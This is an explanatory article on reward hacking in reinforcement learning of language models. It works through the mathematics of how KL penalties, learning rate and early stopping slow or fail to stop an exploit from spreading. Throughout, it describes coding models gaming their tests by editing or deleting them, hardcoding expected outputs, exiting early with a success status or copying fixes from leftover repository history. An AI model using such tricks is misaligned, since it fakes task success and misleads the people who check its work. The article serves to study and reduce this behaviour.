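# KL penalties, learning rate and early stopping as limits on the growth of reward hacking

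## How does reinforcement learning spread an exploit, and what might slow it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Developers of language models use it late in training, once a model can write fluent text and follow instructions. The score, or reward, usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer helps the person who asked or whether a program works. Sometimes a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted the reward to encourage. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call an output of this kind a reward hack or exploit.

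Exploits are often rare at first, but RL raises the frequency of whatever scores well, so a behaviour that appears in one output out of a hundred at the start of training can be the model's usual behaviour by the end. Three ordinary training settings might slow or prevent this. A KL penalty subtracts reward when the model moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself, the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and early stopping ends the run before the exploit becomes common. Much of their appeal is that they are easy to change.

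### One training step

In RL with verifiable rewards, a program computes the reward for each output. For example, a coding model receives a bug report and a copy of the project's code and writes a patch. The program then runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

The model can earn a reward of 1 by fixing the bug or by making the tests pass without fixing it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of training environments built from public code repositories, lists several known ways to do the latter: changing or deleting the tests, writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases, and exiting early with a success status. The paper focuses on a subtler method, in which the model finds the answer in the project's later history. People who build these environments usually copy a whole project and revert it to just before the fix, and if they do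 this carelessly, the later history stays in the copy.

Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. The model, which the RL literature calls the policy and writes as π, samples a batch of outputs. The reward procedure scores them. An optimizer then changes the model's parameters θ, the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the general form of the change:

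Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here x is the prompt and y is the output. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient term makes y more likely, and Ψ measures how good y was. The step makes y more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A common choice for Ψ is the reward minus the batch's average reward.

In an invented example, a model samples 100 patches for a hard bug. One of them edits the tests and passes. The other 99 are honest attempts, of which 9 pass and 90 fail. The average reward is 0.10, so Ψ is +0.9 for every patch that passed and −0.1 for every patch that failed. The total is +0.9 for the exploit and 9 × 0.9 − 90 × 0.1 = −0.9 for the honest attempts. On balance, the step moves probability away from attempting the fix and towards editing the tests, even though nine of the ten rewarded patches were honest. The update gives the exploit the same weight as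 each honest pass because the weight depends only on the score.

The reward advantage, Δ, is the exploit's reward minus the average reward of the outputs it competes with. The exploit always earns 1 and the honest attempts in this batch average 9/99 ≈ 0.09, so Δ is about 0.91. The hack share is the fraction of rewarded outputs that are exploits, here one in ten.

This arithmetic somewhat underestimates the effect of honest work, because the nine good patches also push the model towards whatever made them good. The honest pass rate can therefore rise, and as it approaches 100%, the exploit's advantage Δ shrinks towards zero. Whether the exploit spreads depends partly on how quickly the model learns the task compared with the exploit. On bugs that the model cannot learn to fix, Δ does not shrink.

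An exploit can't earn a reward until the model samples it, so rarity gives some protection. But runs are long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study, used two million sampled outputs per run. At that volume, an exploit that appears once in 10,000 outputs would turn up about 200 times even if no update ever favoured it.

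Experiments on real models show reward hacking growing during RL. *Countdown-Code* (2026) presents a small test environment for reward hacking and tracks how often models cheat on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after supervised fine-tuning (training on example outputs) and 17% after RL. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% in the starting model to 41%, but that rise covers the supervised stage as well as RL, so it can't all be attributed to RL. In the training environment, the models learned to override the program that checked their answers, but on HumanEval they hardcoded the visible tests, so they had apparently learned something broader than a single exploit.

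### Why the proxy and the true reward come apart

The proxy reward is the reward used in training, and the true reward is the quality the designers care about. In the coding example, the proxy is the test result and the true reward is whether the bug is gone.

To study how exploits spread and what slows them, experimenters need a way to detect them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a setup with two evaluators. A leaky evaluator, which exploits can fool, supplies the reward over 500 training steps, and a strict one is used only for auditing. A gap between their pass rates suggests exploits. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or special-casing.

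When the proxy reward comes from tests, it diverges from the true reward because a finite set of tests never fully specifies a working program. Where no program can judge the output, developers use human comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that their reward model had limited capacity and saw a small amount of data from a fairly narrow range of summaries. They trained a series of models against an earlier version of it, each optimizing harder than the last, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people's preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. The stage at which the proxy reward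 still rises while the true reward falls is known as overoptimization.

Newer models show the same behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but performance on outside benchmarks was declining by the end. Patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most responses and to the trained models' reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

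Human judgments can also be the weak point. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize news articles, using labelers who picked the best of several summaries. They had told the labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Training raised the share of summaries that opened with the article's first three words from 10.4% to 77.6%, and the trained model copied whole sentences in 98% of cases. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 84% of articles. The researchers suggested two explanations for this preference. Copied sentences are usually true, which makes it debatable whether the copying counts as an exploit, and labelers could check for copying quickly and did so instead of judging quality. Under either explanation, copying went from a minority behavior to the usual one because it scored well.

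### The reference model and KL divergence

To limit how far a model moves, one needs a fixed point and a measure of distance. The fixed point is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from just before RL began. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the current model and its probability under the reference model, taken over the outputs that the current model produces. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Developers can't sum over every possible output, so they sample outputs from the current model, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences.

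The KL divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. It is not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance, though practitioners call it "KL distance". In the direction used here, it grows large when the current model often produces outputs that the reference model would almost never produce.

Suppose training changes only how often the model chooses an exploit over an honest attempt at the task, and the reference model exploits 1% of the time. If the trained model exploits half the time, its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.96 − 0.34, or about 1.6 nats.

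| Exploit frequency after training | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.61 |
| 90% | 3.82 |
| 100% | 4.61 |

An exploit that starts at a frequency of 1% can double while adding only about 0.004 nats of KL divergence. Reaching 100% takes ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. An exploit that starts at one in 10,000 would need ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, to reach 100%. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their models 6 nats of divergence on one writing task and 10 on another. Either limit would let a 1% exploit become universal, provided that the model's other changes used little of the allowance. In practice, other changes do use some of it, because any change in wording or format adds to the divergence.

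### The KL penalty

A KL penalty puts this measure into the training objective. In place of the expected reward alone, training maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the coefficient β sets how much reward one nat of drift costs. For a single output the model receives r − β · log(π/π_ref). In the coding example with β = 0.1, the exploit at its starting frequency pays no charge at all, because its probability has not changed. Once it makes up half of all outputs, its log-ratio is ln 50 ≈ 3.9, and the charge is 0.39 out of a reward of 1. So the penalty is weakest when the exploit is rare and bites harder as the exploit spreads, until (if training runs long enough) the model settles near a balance that has a closed form, proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Notation varies here. Some papers write the coefficient as 1/β, in which case a large β means a weak penalty.

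A large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty, whereas a KL budget sets a fixed cap on divergence. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used an approach between the two, because runs with the same penalty coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. They chose a target divergence and had a controller adjust β after each update, raising it by at most 2% when the divergence was above the target and lowering it by at most 2% when it was below.

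They had taken the KL term from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, and they gave several reasons for it. It encourages varied outputs and keeps the model within the range where the reward model is valid. In their writing tasks it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only style. Without it, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings of exclamation marks and repeated words. Stiennon and colleagues kept the term the following year for the first two reasons. The second is the one that concerns reward hacking, because the reward model had learned from outputs like the reference model's and its scores are less reliable on other outputs.

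An accident in the 2019 work shows that a KL penalty can keep a model's language natural without stopping it from optimizing for the wrong content. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote natural language, but it optimized for the content labelers would rate lowest, and so produced sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the motivation for the KL penalty "is not widely understood", even though the penalty is part of the standard objective. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the usual practical reasons for using it: steadier results, fluent text and less reward hacking. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course that many recent recipes for RL with verifiable rewards omit the penalty.

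### The learning rate and early stopping

The learning rate, α, multiplies the gradient in every update:

θ ← θ + α · ∇J(θ)

where J is the expected reward, minus the KL penalty if there is one. Halving α halves the step and leaves its direction alone. Typical values are tiny. Ziegler and colleagues used about 0.000014 for their writing tasks and half that for summarization.

Each gradient is estimated from a limited number of samples and is noisy when rewards are mostly 0 or 1. A small learning rate α helps because the model averages over more batches before it moves far. This might also slow reward hacking, since one lucky exploit in one batch would shift the model less, and honest skill would have time to develop before the exploit takes hold. But α scales the push towards honest solutions by the same factor as the push towards the exploit, so it is not obvious that a smaller value changes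 which of them prevails.

Early stopping means ending training while the proxy reward is still rising, or going back to a version of the model saved at that stage. Overoptimization can make true reward climb to a peak and then decline, in which case the best model is the one at the peak. Developers might stop after a fixed number of steps, at a chosen KL divergence, or when an independent measure of quality starts to fall.

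The hard part of early stopping is finding a measure independent of the reward. In ordinary machine learning, people stop when a model starts to overfit, meaning that its score improves on the training examples but gets worse on held-out ones. Lambert's textbook explains that an overoptimized model, by contrast, really has improved at the proxy, and the improvement can carry over to new examples. A coding model that edited more and more of its tests would therefore keep scoring better on held-out bugs with the same weak tests. Knowing when to stop takes a stricter evaluator, a human reader or some other check outside the reward. Somebody also has to be watching during training. In the sign-flip accident, the researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

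### Delay, final frequency and trade-off

A claim that some setting "reduces reward hacking" can mean several things, and a result of one sort does not establish another.

**Delay** means that the exploit takes longer to spread. Suppose it makes up half of all outputs by step 200 in one run, but only by step 800 in a second run with a lower learning rate. If both runs end with 95% exploits, the lower learning rate only delayed the exploit. The delay is still useful if the model learns the task in the meantime, or if training ends before step 800. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that constraining each gradient to directions typical of clean training runs "delays shortcut exploitation" in mathematical reasoning and better preserves task performance. A later onset alone doesn't show how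 common the exploit would become if training continued.

**Final frequency** is the hack rate at which the model settles. It depends on the training pressures that remain when the model stops changing. A KL penalty grows as the model drifts from its reference, so it could plausibly lower the final frequency, while a lower learning rate might not, because it only rescales each step. Measuring final frequency requires long runs, because the hack rate at the end of a short run may still be rising.

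The trade-off is how much true reward the model gains for a given amount of drift. A stronger KL penalty, a lower learning rate or earlier stopping can reduce exploits simply by reducing all learning. A coding model that never changes picks up no new exploits, but it also gets no better at fixing bugs. A fair comparison therefore measures true reward at equal KL divergence. In synthetic experiments, true reward is the score from a second, fixed "gold" reward model that training does not optimize. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares training schedules by gold reward against KL. In its tests on a small summarization model, one change to the schedule gave a better trade-off but only "perhaps" a higher reward in the long run.

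## How strong must a KL penalty be to hold back an exploit?

An exact formula gives the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, in terms of the reference model, the reward and the penalty coefficient β. We can use it to calculate how often that policy uses an exploit.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, with π(y) as the probability of output y, the penalized objective is

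J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Now build another distribution out of the reference model. Multiply each output's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The term β · log Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so J is highest when π equals π*. This requires Z to be finite, which is true whenever the reward has an upper limit but can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

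Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. Their appendix derives the result for β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for any β. Korbak and his co-authors wanted to explain why the penalty keeps text fluent and varied. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect.

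In the Bayesian reading, β sets how strongly one unit of reward counts as evidence. At β = 1, passing the tests multiplies an output's odds relative to a failing output by 2.7. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and at β = 0.04 it is about 72 billion.

### A rare exploit with no honest competition

Dividing π* for one output by π* for another cancels Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

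If the outputs an exploit competes with all earn the same reward, and the exploit earns Δ more, its odds grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β).

Suppose a coding model faces a bug it can't fix. Every honest attempt earns 0 and editing the tests earns 1, so Δ = 1. The reference model edits the tests once in 10,000 attempts, which is odds of 1 to 9,999. The exploit reaches half of all outputs when its odds grow by a factor of 9,999, which happens at β = 1/ln 9,999, or about 0.109. Holding it to 1% of outputs limits its odds to 1 to 99, which is growth by a factor of 101 and requires β = 1/ln 101, or about 0.22.

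| β | Exploit frequency at the optimum | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 0.28% | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 7.3% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 5.7 |
| 0.08 | 96% | 8.7 |
| 0.04 | over 99.9999% | 9.2 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the exploit's share of outputs from 1.5% to 69%, and at β = 0.04 the exploit takes over completely. A developer whose coefficient is off by a factor of two can therefore get a very different model.

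In general, β must be at least Δ divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the exploit's odds may grow. The required β is therefore proportional to Δ, and rescaling the rewards so that a pass earns 10 raises every threshold above tenfold. The exploit's initial rarity has much less effect, because the required β depends on it only through a logarithm. An exploit that starts at one in a million, a hundred times rarer, still reaches half of all outputs at β of about 0.072, and holding it to 1% takes a β of about 0.108.

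The KL column stops rising at 9.2 nats, the KL divergence of a policy that always uses an exploit with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. For an exploit with reference probability p0, the maximum is ln(1/p0). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same maximum for any pass-or-fail reward, with p0 as the reference model's pass rate. Always hacking earns 1 − 9.2β after the penalty, while staying with the reference model earns almost nothing. At β = 0.04, the penalty for always hacking is 0.37, against a reward of 1.

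A long output doesn't by itself increase this KL divergence, because p0 is the total probability of all the patches that edit the tests. Any particular 500-line patch has a minuscule probability under the reference model, but only the total matters as long as the trained model keeps the reference model's proportions among those patches. A model that always produced the same patch, word for word, would have a much larger KL divergence.

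### When honest work also passes

The thresholds above assume that no honest attempt succeeds. When some do, they earn the same reward as the exploit, so Δ between them is zero and exp(0/β) is 1 at every β. The odds of an exploit relative to an honest pass therefore stay the same as in the reference model.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) gives a proposition, credited to earlier work, that at its KL-penalized optimum, RL with verifiable rewards changes how often the model passes the check but not the mixture of outputs that pass. For each prompt, the share of passing outputs that are hacks is therefore the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

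If the reference model fixes a bug honestly 20% of the time and exploits the tests 0.01% of the time, the hack share is 0.01/20.01, or about 0.05%, both before and after training. If it fixes a harder bug honestly only 0.001% of the time and exploits the tests at the same 0.01% rate, the hack share is 0.01/0.011, or 91%. The table shows the result for each bug at the optimum.

| | Easier bug: honest fix | Easier bug: exploit | Harder bug: honest fix | Harder bug: exploit | Hack share over both bugs |
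|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| β = 0.22 | 96% | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1% |
| β = 0.04 | 99.95% | 0.05% | 9% | 91% | 45% |

On the easier bug, the exploit stays rare even with a very weak penalty. It rises from 0.01% to 0.05% of outputs and stops there, because honest fixes come to make up the rest and the exploit's advantage Δ falls from 0.8 to almost nothing.

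On the harder bug, β has a large effect, but the setting that holds the exploit to 0.9% also holds the honest fix to 0.09%. A KL penalty discourages rare outputs whether they are exploits or correct solutions. This is a drawback because the reason for running RL is often to teach a model to solve problems that it rarely solves.

In the last column, the hack share over both bugs rises from 0.1% to 45% at β = 0.04, although the hack share on each bug does not change. The pooled share rises because the easier bug supplied nearly all the passes before training, and each bug supplies half afterwards. Someone who saw only the pooled figure could wrongly conclude that RL had made the model more inclined to cheat on a given task. Li and colleagues found the same effect in their test environment, where pure filtering would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points, so they report hack shares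 prompt by prompt.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) show in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on passing. This is the distribution one would get by sampling repeatedly from the reference model and keeping only the outputs that pass. Dymetman points out that at exactly β = 0, every policy that always passes earns the same score, so the objective does not favour a model that always fixes the bug over one that always edits the tests. In theory, then, even a tiny penalty helps by breaking ties in favour of the reference model's mix of passing outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some researchers set β to zero anyway.

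Dymetman prefers that developers choose a target pass rate and compute β from it, since the same β has very different effects on different starting points. To reach a 90% pass rate, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. This is a clearer way to set the coefficient, but if exploits can fool the check, they count toward the target. On the harder bug, at a 90% pass rate, 82% of attempts would be exploits and 8% would be honest fixes.

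These results assume that exploits and honest fixes earn exactly the same reward, which is true when a program returns 0 or 1 but not when a learned reward model assigns the score. Suppose a reward model scores an exploit 0.1 above an honest success. On the easier bug, at β = 0.04, the exploit's odds against honest fixes grow by a factor of exp(2.5), about 12, and the hack share rises from 0.05% to 0.6%. At β = 0.01 the factor is exp(10) and the hack share reaches 92%. If the reward favours the exploit even slightly, a weak enough penalty lets the exploit dominate, however good the model's honest work is.

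### A penalty or a budget

Under a KL budget, training maximizes the reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K. For one prompt and one fixed reward, this is the same problem as training with a KL penalty. Dymetman shows that for a pass-or-fail reward, any one of β, the pass rate at the optimum and the KL divergence determines the other two. A budget of 0.036 nats and a penalty with β = 0.217 both hold the one-in-10,000 exploit to 1% of outputs when nothing else earns a reward.

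A KL penalty and a KL budget differ once the reward changes. If the exploit earns 2 instead of 1, the factor of 101 under the penalty becomes 101², and the exploit goes from 1% of outputs to about 50%. Under the budget it stays at 1%, because the KL divergence needed to reach a given exploit frequency depends on the reference model and not on the reward. Nobody knows in advance how much the best available exploit will earn, so a budget is safer in this respect.

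The difficulty is making the KL budget small enough. On the easier bug, raising the honest pass rate from 20% to 90% takes about 1.1 nats of KL. On the harder bug, the same budget could let the exploit reach about 17% of outputs. The 6-nat and 10-nat limits that Ziegler and colleagues used on their writing tasks are far looser. If an exploit started at one in 10,000 outputs and nothing else used the budget, it could reach 72% of outputs with 6 nats and 100% with 10.

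Their adaptive controller also differs from a cap because it lowers β whenever the divergence is below the target, which weakens the penalty until the model drifts as far as the target allows. If the exploit were the only way to earn a reward, a controller with a 6-nat target would settle at a β of about 0.099 and leave the exploit at the same 72%. Using the target this way removes the sensitivity to the size of the reward, but the model still drifts all the way to the target.

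According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties in practice often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL threshold. If so, the choice between the two matters less than the size of the limit.

Some algorithms limit each update instead of the total drift. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, discourages any single update that moves the model far from its previous version. This limit doesn't involve the original reference model, so small moves can add up. Li and colleagues applied 400 updates, each of which multiplied an output's probability by exp(0.05 · r) and renormalized. The result is exactly the optimum of a KL penalty with β = 0.05. At that optimum, an exploit that starts as one in 10,000 outputs and has no honest competition makes up more than 99.99% of outputs. Moving the reference model forward during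 training has a similar effect, since the exploit's odds can then grow by exp(Δ/β) again from each new starting point.

### What β means in the code

The thresholds above apply to KL over whole outputs, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The KL divergence of a whole output is the expected sum of the divergences at each token (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the output, while the penalty is spread over the tokens (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook).

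If the code sums the token penalties, β has the same meaning as in the formulas. If it averages them over T tokens and leaves the reward alone, the effective coefficient is β/T. For outputs of 1,000 tokens, a nominal β of 0.22 becomes 0.00022, which is far too weak to hold back the exploit in the example. Holding the exploit to 1% would take a nominal β of about 217. Averaging leaves the effective coefficient at β if the code also divides the reward's contribution by T, so a developer has to check both terms.

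Averaging the KL divergence over tokens can also hide an exploit from anyone monitoring it. Suppose a coding model's hack depends on one token, where it opens the test file instead of the source file. Once the model always makes this choice, that token contributes 9.2 nats. The rest of the output contributes almost nothing, because it is roughly what the reference model would have written after the same choice. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 0.009 nats per token, so the model appears to have barely changed.

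Developers estimate the KL penalty from samples, and some popular estimates don't impose the penalty that the formula describes. Subtracting each sampled output's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), from the reward works correctly. But Tang and Munos show that if a developer instead puts the log-ratio in the loss function and differentiates it, the resulting gradient averages to zero. The penalty then only adds noise to training, however large β is.

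Another common estimate adds a correction term to the log-ratio to make it less noisy. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RL with verifiable rewards, puts this version into the loss. Tang and Munos show that doing so penalizes the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), and that the optimum changes to

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Reversing the divergence changes these thresholds. For a rare exploit that earns 1 while everything else earns 0, the formula leaves honest attempts with a share of about β, for any β below 1, and gives the exploit the rest. At β = 0.22, which held the exploit to 1% under the intended penalty, the exploit now makes up 78% of outputs. Holding it to 1% takes β of about 1. The exploit's rarity hardly matters any more, because the reversed divergence penalizes the model for abandoning the reference model's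 usual outputs, not for taking up unusual ones. Even a weak penalty of this kind prevents a complete takeover, though, with 4% of attempts remaining honest at β = 0.04. These figures treat the exploit as a single decision. For long outputs, Tang and Munos note that the token-by-token version of this loss doesn't correspond exactly to any divergence between whole outputs.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared both estimates in both positions while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Only the plain log-ratio, subtracted from the reward, gives an unbiased gradient of the intended penalty, and configurations with unbiased gradients produced more accurate models. Putting the log-ratio into the loss made some runs unstable, and subtracting the corrected estimate from the reward led to collapse. Shah and colleagues measured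 accuracy, not reward hacking, but their results and the arithmetic above mean that two teams can report the same β and still limit an exploit to quite different degrees.

### Whether training gets there

The frequencies in this section are those a model would reach if the optimizer found the best policy and the model could represent it. In real training, either condition may fail.

Dymetman calls the optimizer's shortfall the optimization gap. It arises partly because an output's probability changes directly only when the model samples it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* reports a small experiment in which DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed a prompt with at most two tokens under a reward that discouraged toxic text. Standard RL quickly cut the probability of offensive completions but then made little further progress,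 which fits the researchers' expectation that these completions would become too rare to appear in the samples. The probability of an exploit that seldom appears in a batch should also change slowly, so a short run could end with the exploit far below the frequency the formula predicts.

The other shortfall, which Dymetman calls misspecification, arises when no setting of the model's parameters produces the optimum. He illustrates it with a toy model that writes three-token sequences. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass because their first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the one before, so it can't reliably match the last token to the first. The optimum for a very small β would spread its probability over all nine passing sequences, but the trained model concentrated on the few that were easiest to produce. At β = 0.2, three sequences made up 97% of its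 outputs, and at β = 0.05 a single sequence made up 99.3%.

This matters for the filter result, which says that the mixture of passing outputs stays the same. Exiting early with a success status is one simple habit that could work on every bug, while honest fixes differ from bug to bug. If training favours passing outputs that are easy to represent, the hack share might end up well above the inherited one. This extrapolates from a toy model, though, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The hack share could also fall below the inherited one. Kruszewski and colleagues explain that the KL divergence in this objective penalizes a model for producing outputs that the optimum makes rare, but penalizes it little for dropping some of the outputs that the optimum includes. A rare exploit could be among those dropped.

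In Li and colleagues' experiments with a small trained model, the hack share ended above the inherited value in some runs and below it in others, depending partly on the learning rate.

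## Does a lower learning rate prevent an exploit from spreading, or only delay it?

The best policy under a KL penalty does not depend on the learning rate α, so α can affect reward hacking only by changing the path that training takes. When steps are very small and gradients are exact, α changes only the speed of training, so a lower value delays an exploit without preventing it. Real training takes larger steps and estimates gradients from samples, and in some experiments the step size determined whether an exploit spread or shrank.

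### How fast an exploit grows

Suppose a model chooses between an exploit and an honest attempt, and a single parameter θ sets the log-odds of the exploit. The exploit's probability is then p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ). If the exploit earns Δ more than the honest attempt, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to θ is Δp(1−p), and one step raises θ by αΔp(1−p). A small rise in θ raises p by p(1−p) times as much. With t counting steps,

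dp/dt = αΔ · p²(1−p)²

One factor of p appears because the exploit's contribution to the gradient is weighted by how often the model produces it. The other appears because a given change in log-odds moves a small probability less than a moderate one. Together, they make an exploit that appears in one of every 10,000 outputs gain probability about 10,000 times more slowly than one that appears in one of every 100.

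The multiplicative updates from the previous section, which scale each output's probability by exp(α · r), raise the log-odds of the exploit by αΔ at every step, however rare it is. This gives

dp/dt = αΔ · p(1−p)

This is the logistic curve that also describes a simple epidemic. The table shows how many steps an exploit takes to reach half of all outputs when αΔ = 0.1.

| Starting frequency | Steps to 50%, exact gradient | Steps to 50%, multiplicative update |
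|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,082 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 10,128 | 69 |
| 0.01% | 100,174 | 92 |

Under the exact gradient, the waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the exploit's initial share of outputs, so rare exploits take much longer to spread. Under the multiplicative update, the waiting time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. In both cases, the exploit's share stays almost flat for a long time and then climbs. Once an exploit that started at 0.01% reaches half of all outputs, it needs only another 133 steps to reach 90% under the exact gradient, or 22 under the multiplicative update.

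Most developers use the Adam optimizer, which falls between these two cases. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a tiny but steady gradient moves a parameter almost as far as a large one. With exact gradients, Adam would raise θ by about α per step at any value of p, much as the multiplicative update does. With sampled gradients, the signal from a rare exploit has to stand out from the noise, so growth is probably slower.

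### A smaller step also slows honest work

In both growth laws, α appears only in the product αt, so halving α gives the same curve over twice as many steps. The same is true of a model with millions of parameters. As the steps shrink, training approaches a continuous path called the gradient flow, which is determined by the starting model and the reward. A KL penalty changes the path and where it ends, but α still affects only how fast training moves along it.

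So in this limit, for a fixed number of steps, halving α is the same as stopping the original run halfway. The model exploits less, but it has also learned less of everything else, so the lower rate doesn't let it learn more honest skill before the exploit spreads.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied what happens along this path when a program sometimes accepts wrong answers. They assumed that it never rejects a correct one. In their simplest example, a model has one parameter each for a correct response, a hack and a rejected response. The log-odds of the hack against the correct response then change at the rate

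(1 − V) · (p_H − p_G)

where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the hack and the correct response, and V is the pass rate. Whichever passing response is already more common gains on the other. This differs from the optimum under a KL penalty, where the two keep their original odds.

On the easier of the two bugs from the previous section, the model starts with an honest fix in 20% of attempts and an exploit in 0.01%. By the time honest fixes reach 95%, the exploit has fallen to about 0.005%. On the harder bug, the exploit starts ten times as common as the honest fix. By the time the exploit reaches 90% of attempts, honest fixes make up only about 0.03%, and the hack share is above 99.9% instead of the 91% that the filter result predicts. The learning rate doesn't affect any of these figures.

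Language models don't keep a separate parameter for each response, so a step that favours one response moves others too. For that general case, Moya and colleagues prove that the hack share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Each s is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log-probability of one group of responses: hacks (H), correct responses (G) or rejected responses (N). The hack share is q. The first term is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and if the directions stay fixed, it grows with q, so a hack that has become more common tends to spread further. The learning rate does not appear in this condition either. The condition applies only to the current moment, and the balance can change later in the run.

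True reward can improve while the hack share rises, if the pass rate rises fast enough to compensate. In simulated one-step decision problems, Moya and colleagues applied the same learning process to models that started with hack shares of 10%, 30% and 50%. Correctness improved throughout in the 10% case, improved and then declined in the 30% case, and declined from the beginning in the 50% case. The starting mix therefore accounted for the different outcomes.

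They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grading program checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and earlier ones wrong, so the model could hack the task by copying the hint, which passed despite being wrong. They first gave the model supervised training on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of RL, its pass rate on test prompts was 99.4%, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct. The hack took over this quickly partly because it was already common when RL began.

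Their analysis also shows that a KL penalty, unlike a learning rate, can limit the KL divergence from the reference model however long training lasts. If training starts at the reference model and follows the gradient flow, the divergence never exceeds (1 − V₀)/β, where V₀ is the initial pass rate. This limit is loose. For the one-in-10,000 exploit at β = 0.22, it allows about 4.5 nats, while the divergence at the optimum is 0.036 nats.

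### What sampling changes

An exploit that the model never samples contributes nothing to an update. If a coding model produces 256 outputs per step, an exploit that occurs in one of every 10,000 outputs appears about once every 39 steps. The chance that it never appears in 200 steps is about 0.6%. For an exploit ten times rarer, that chance is about 60%. The learning rate does not affect these chances, but a developer who lowers it and adds steps to compensate gives the model more opportunities to find the exploit.

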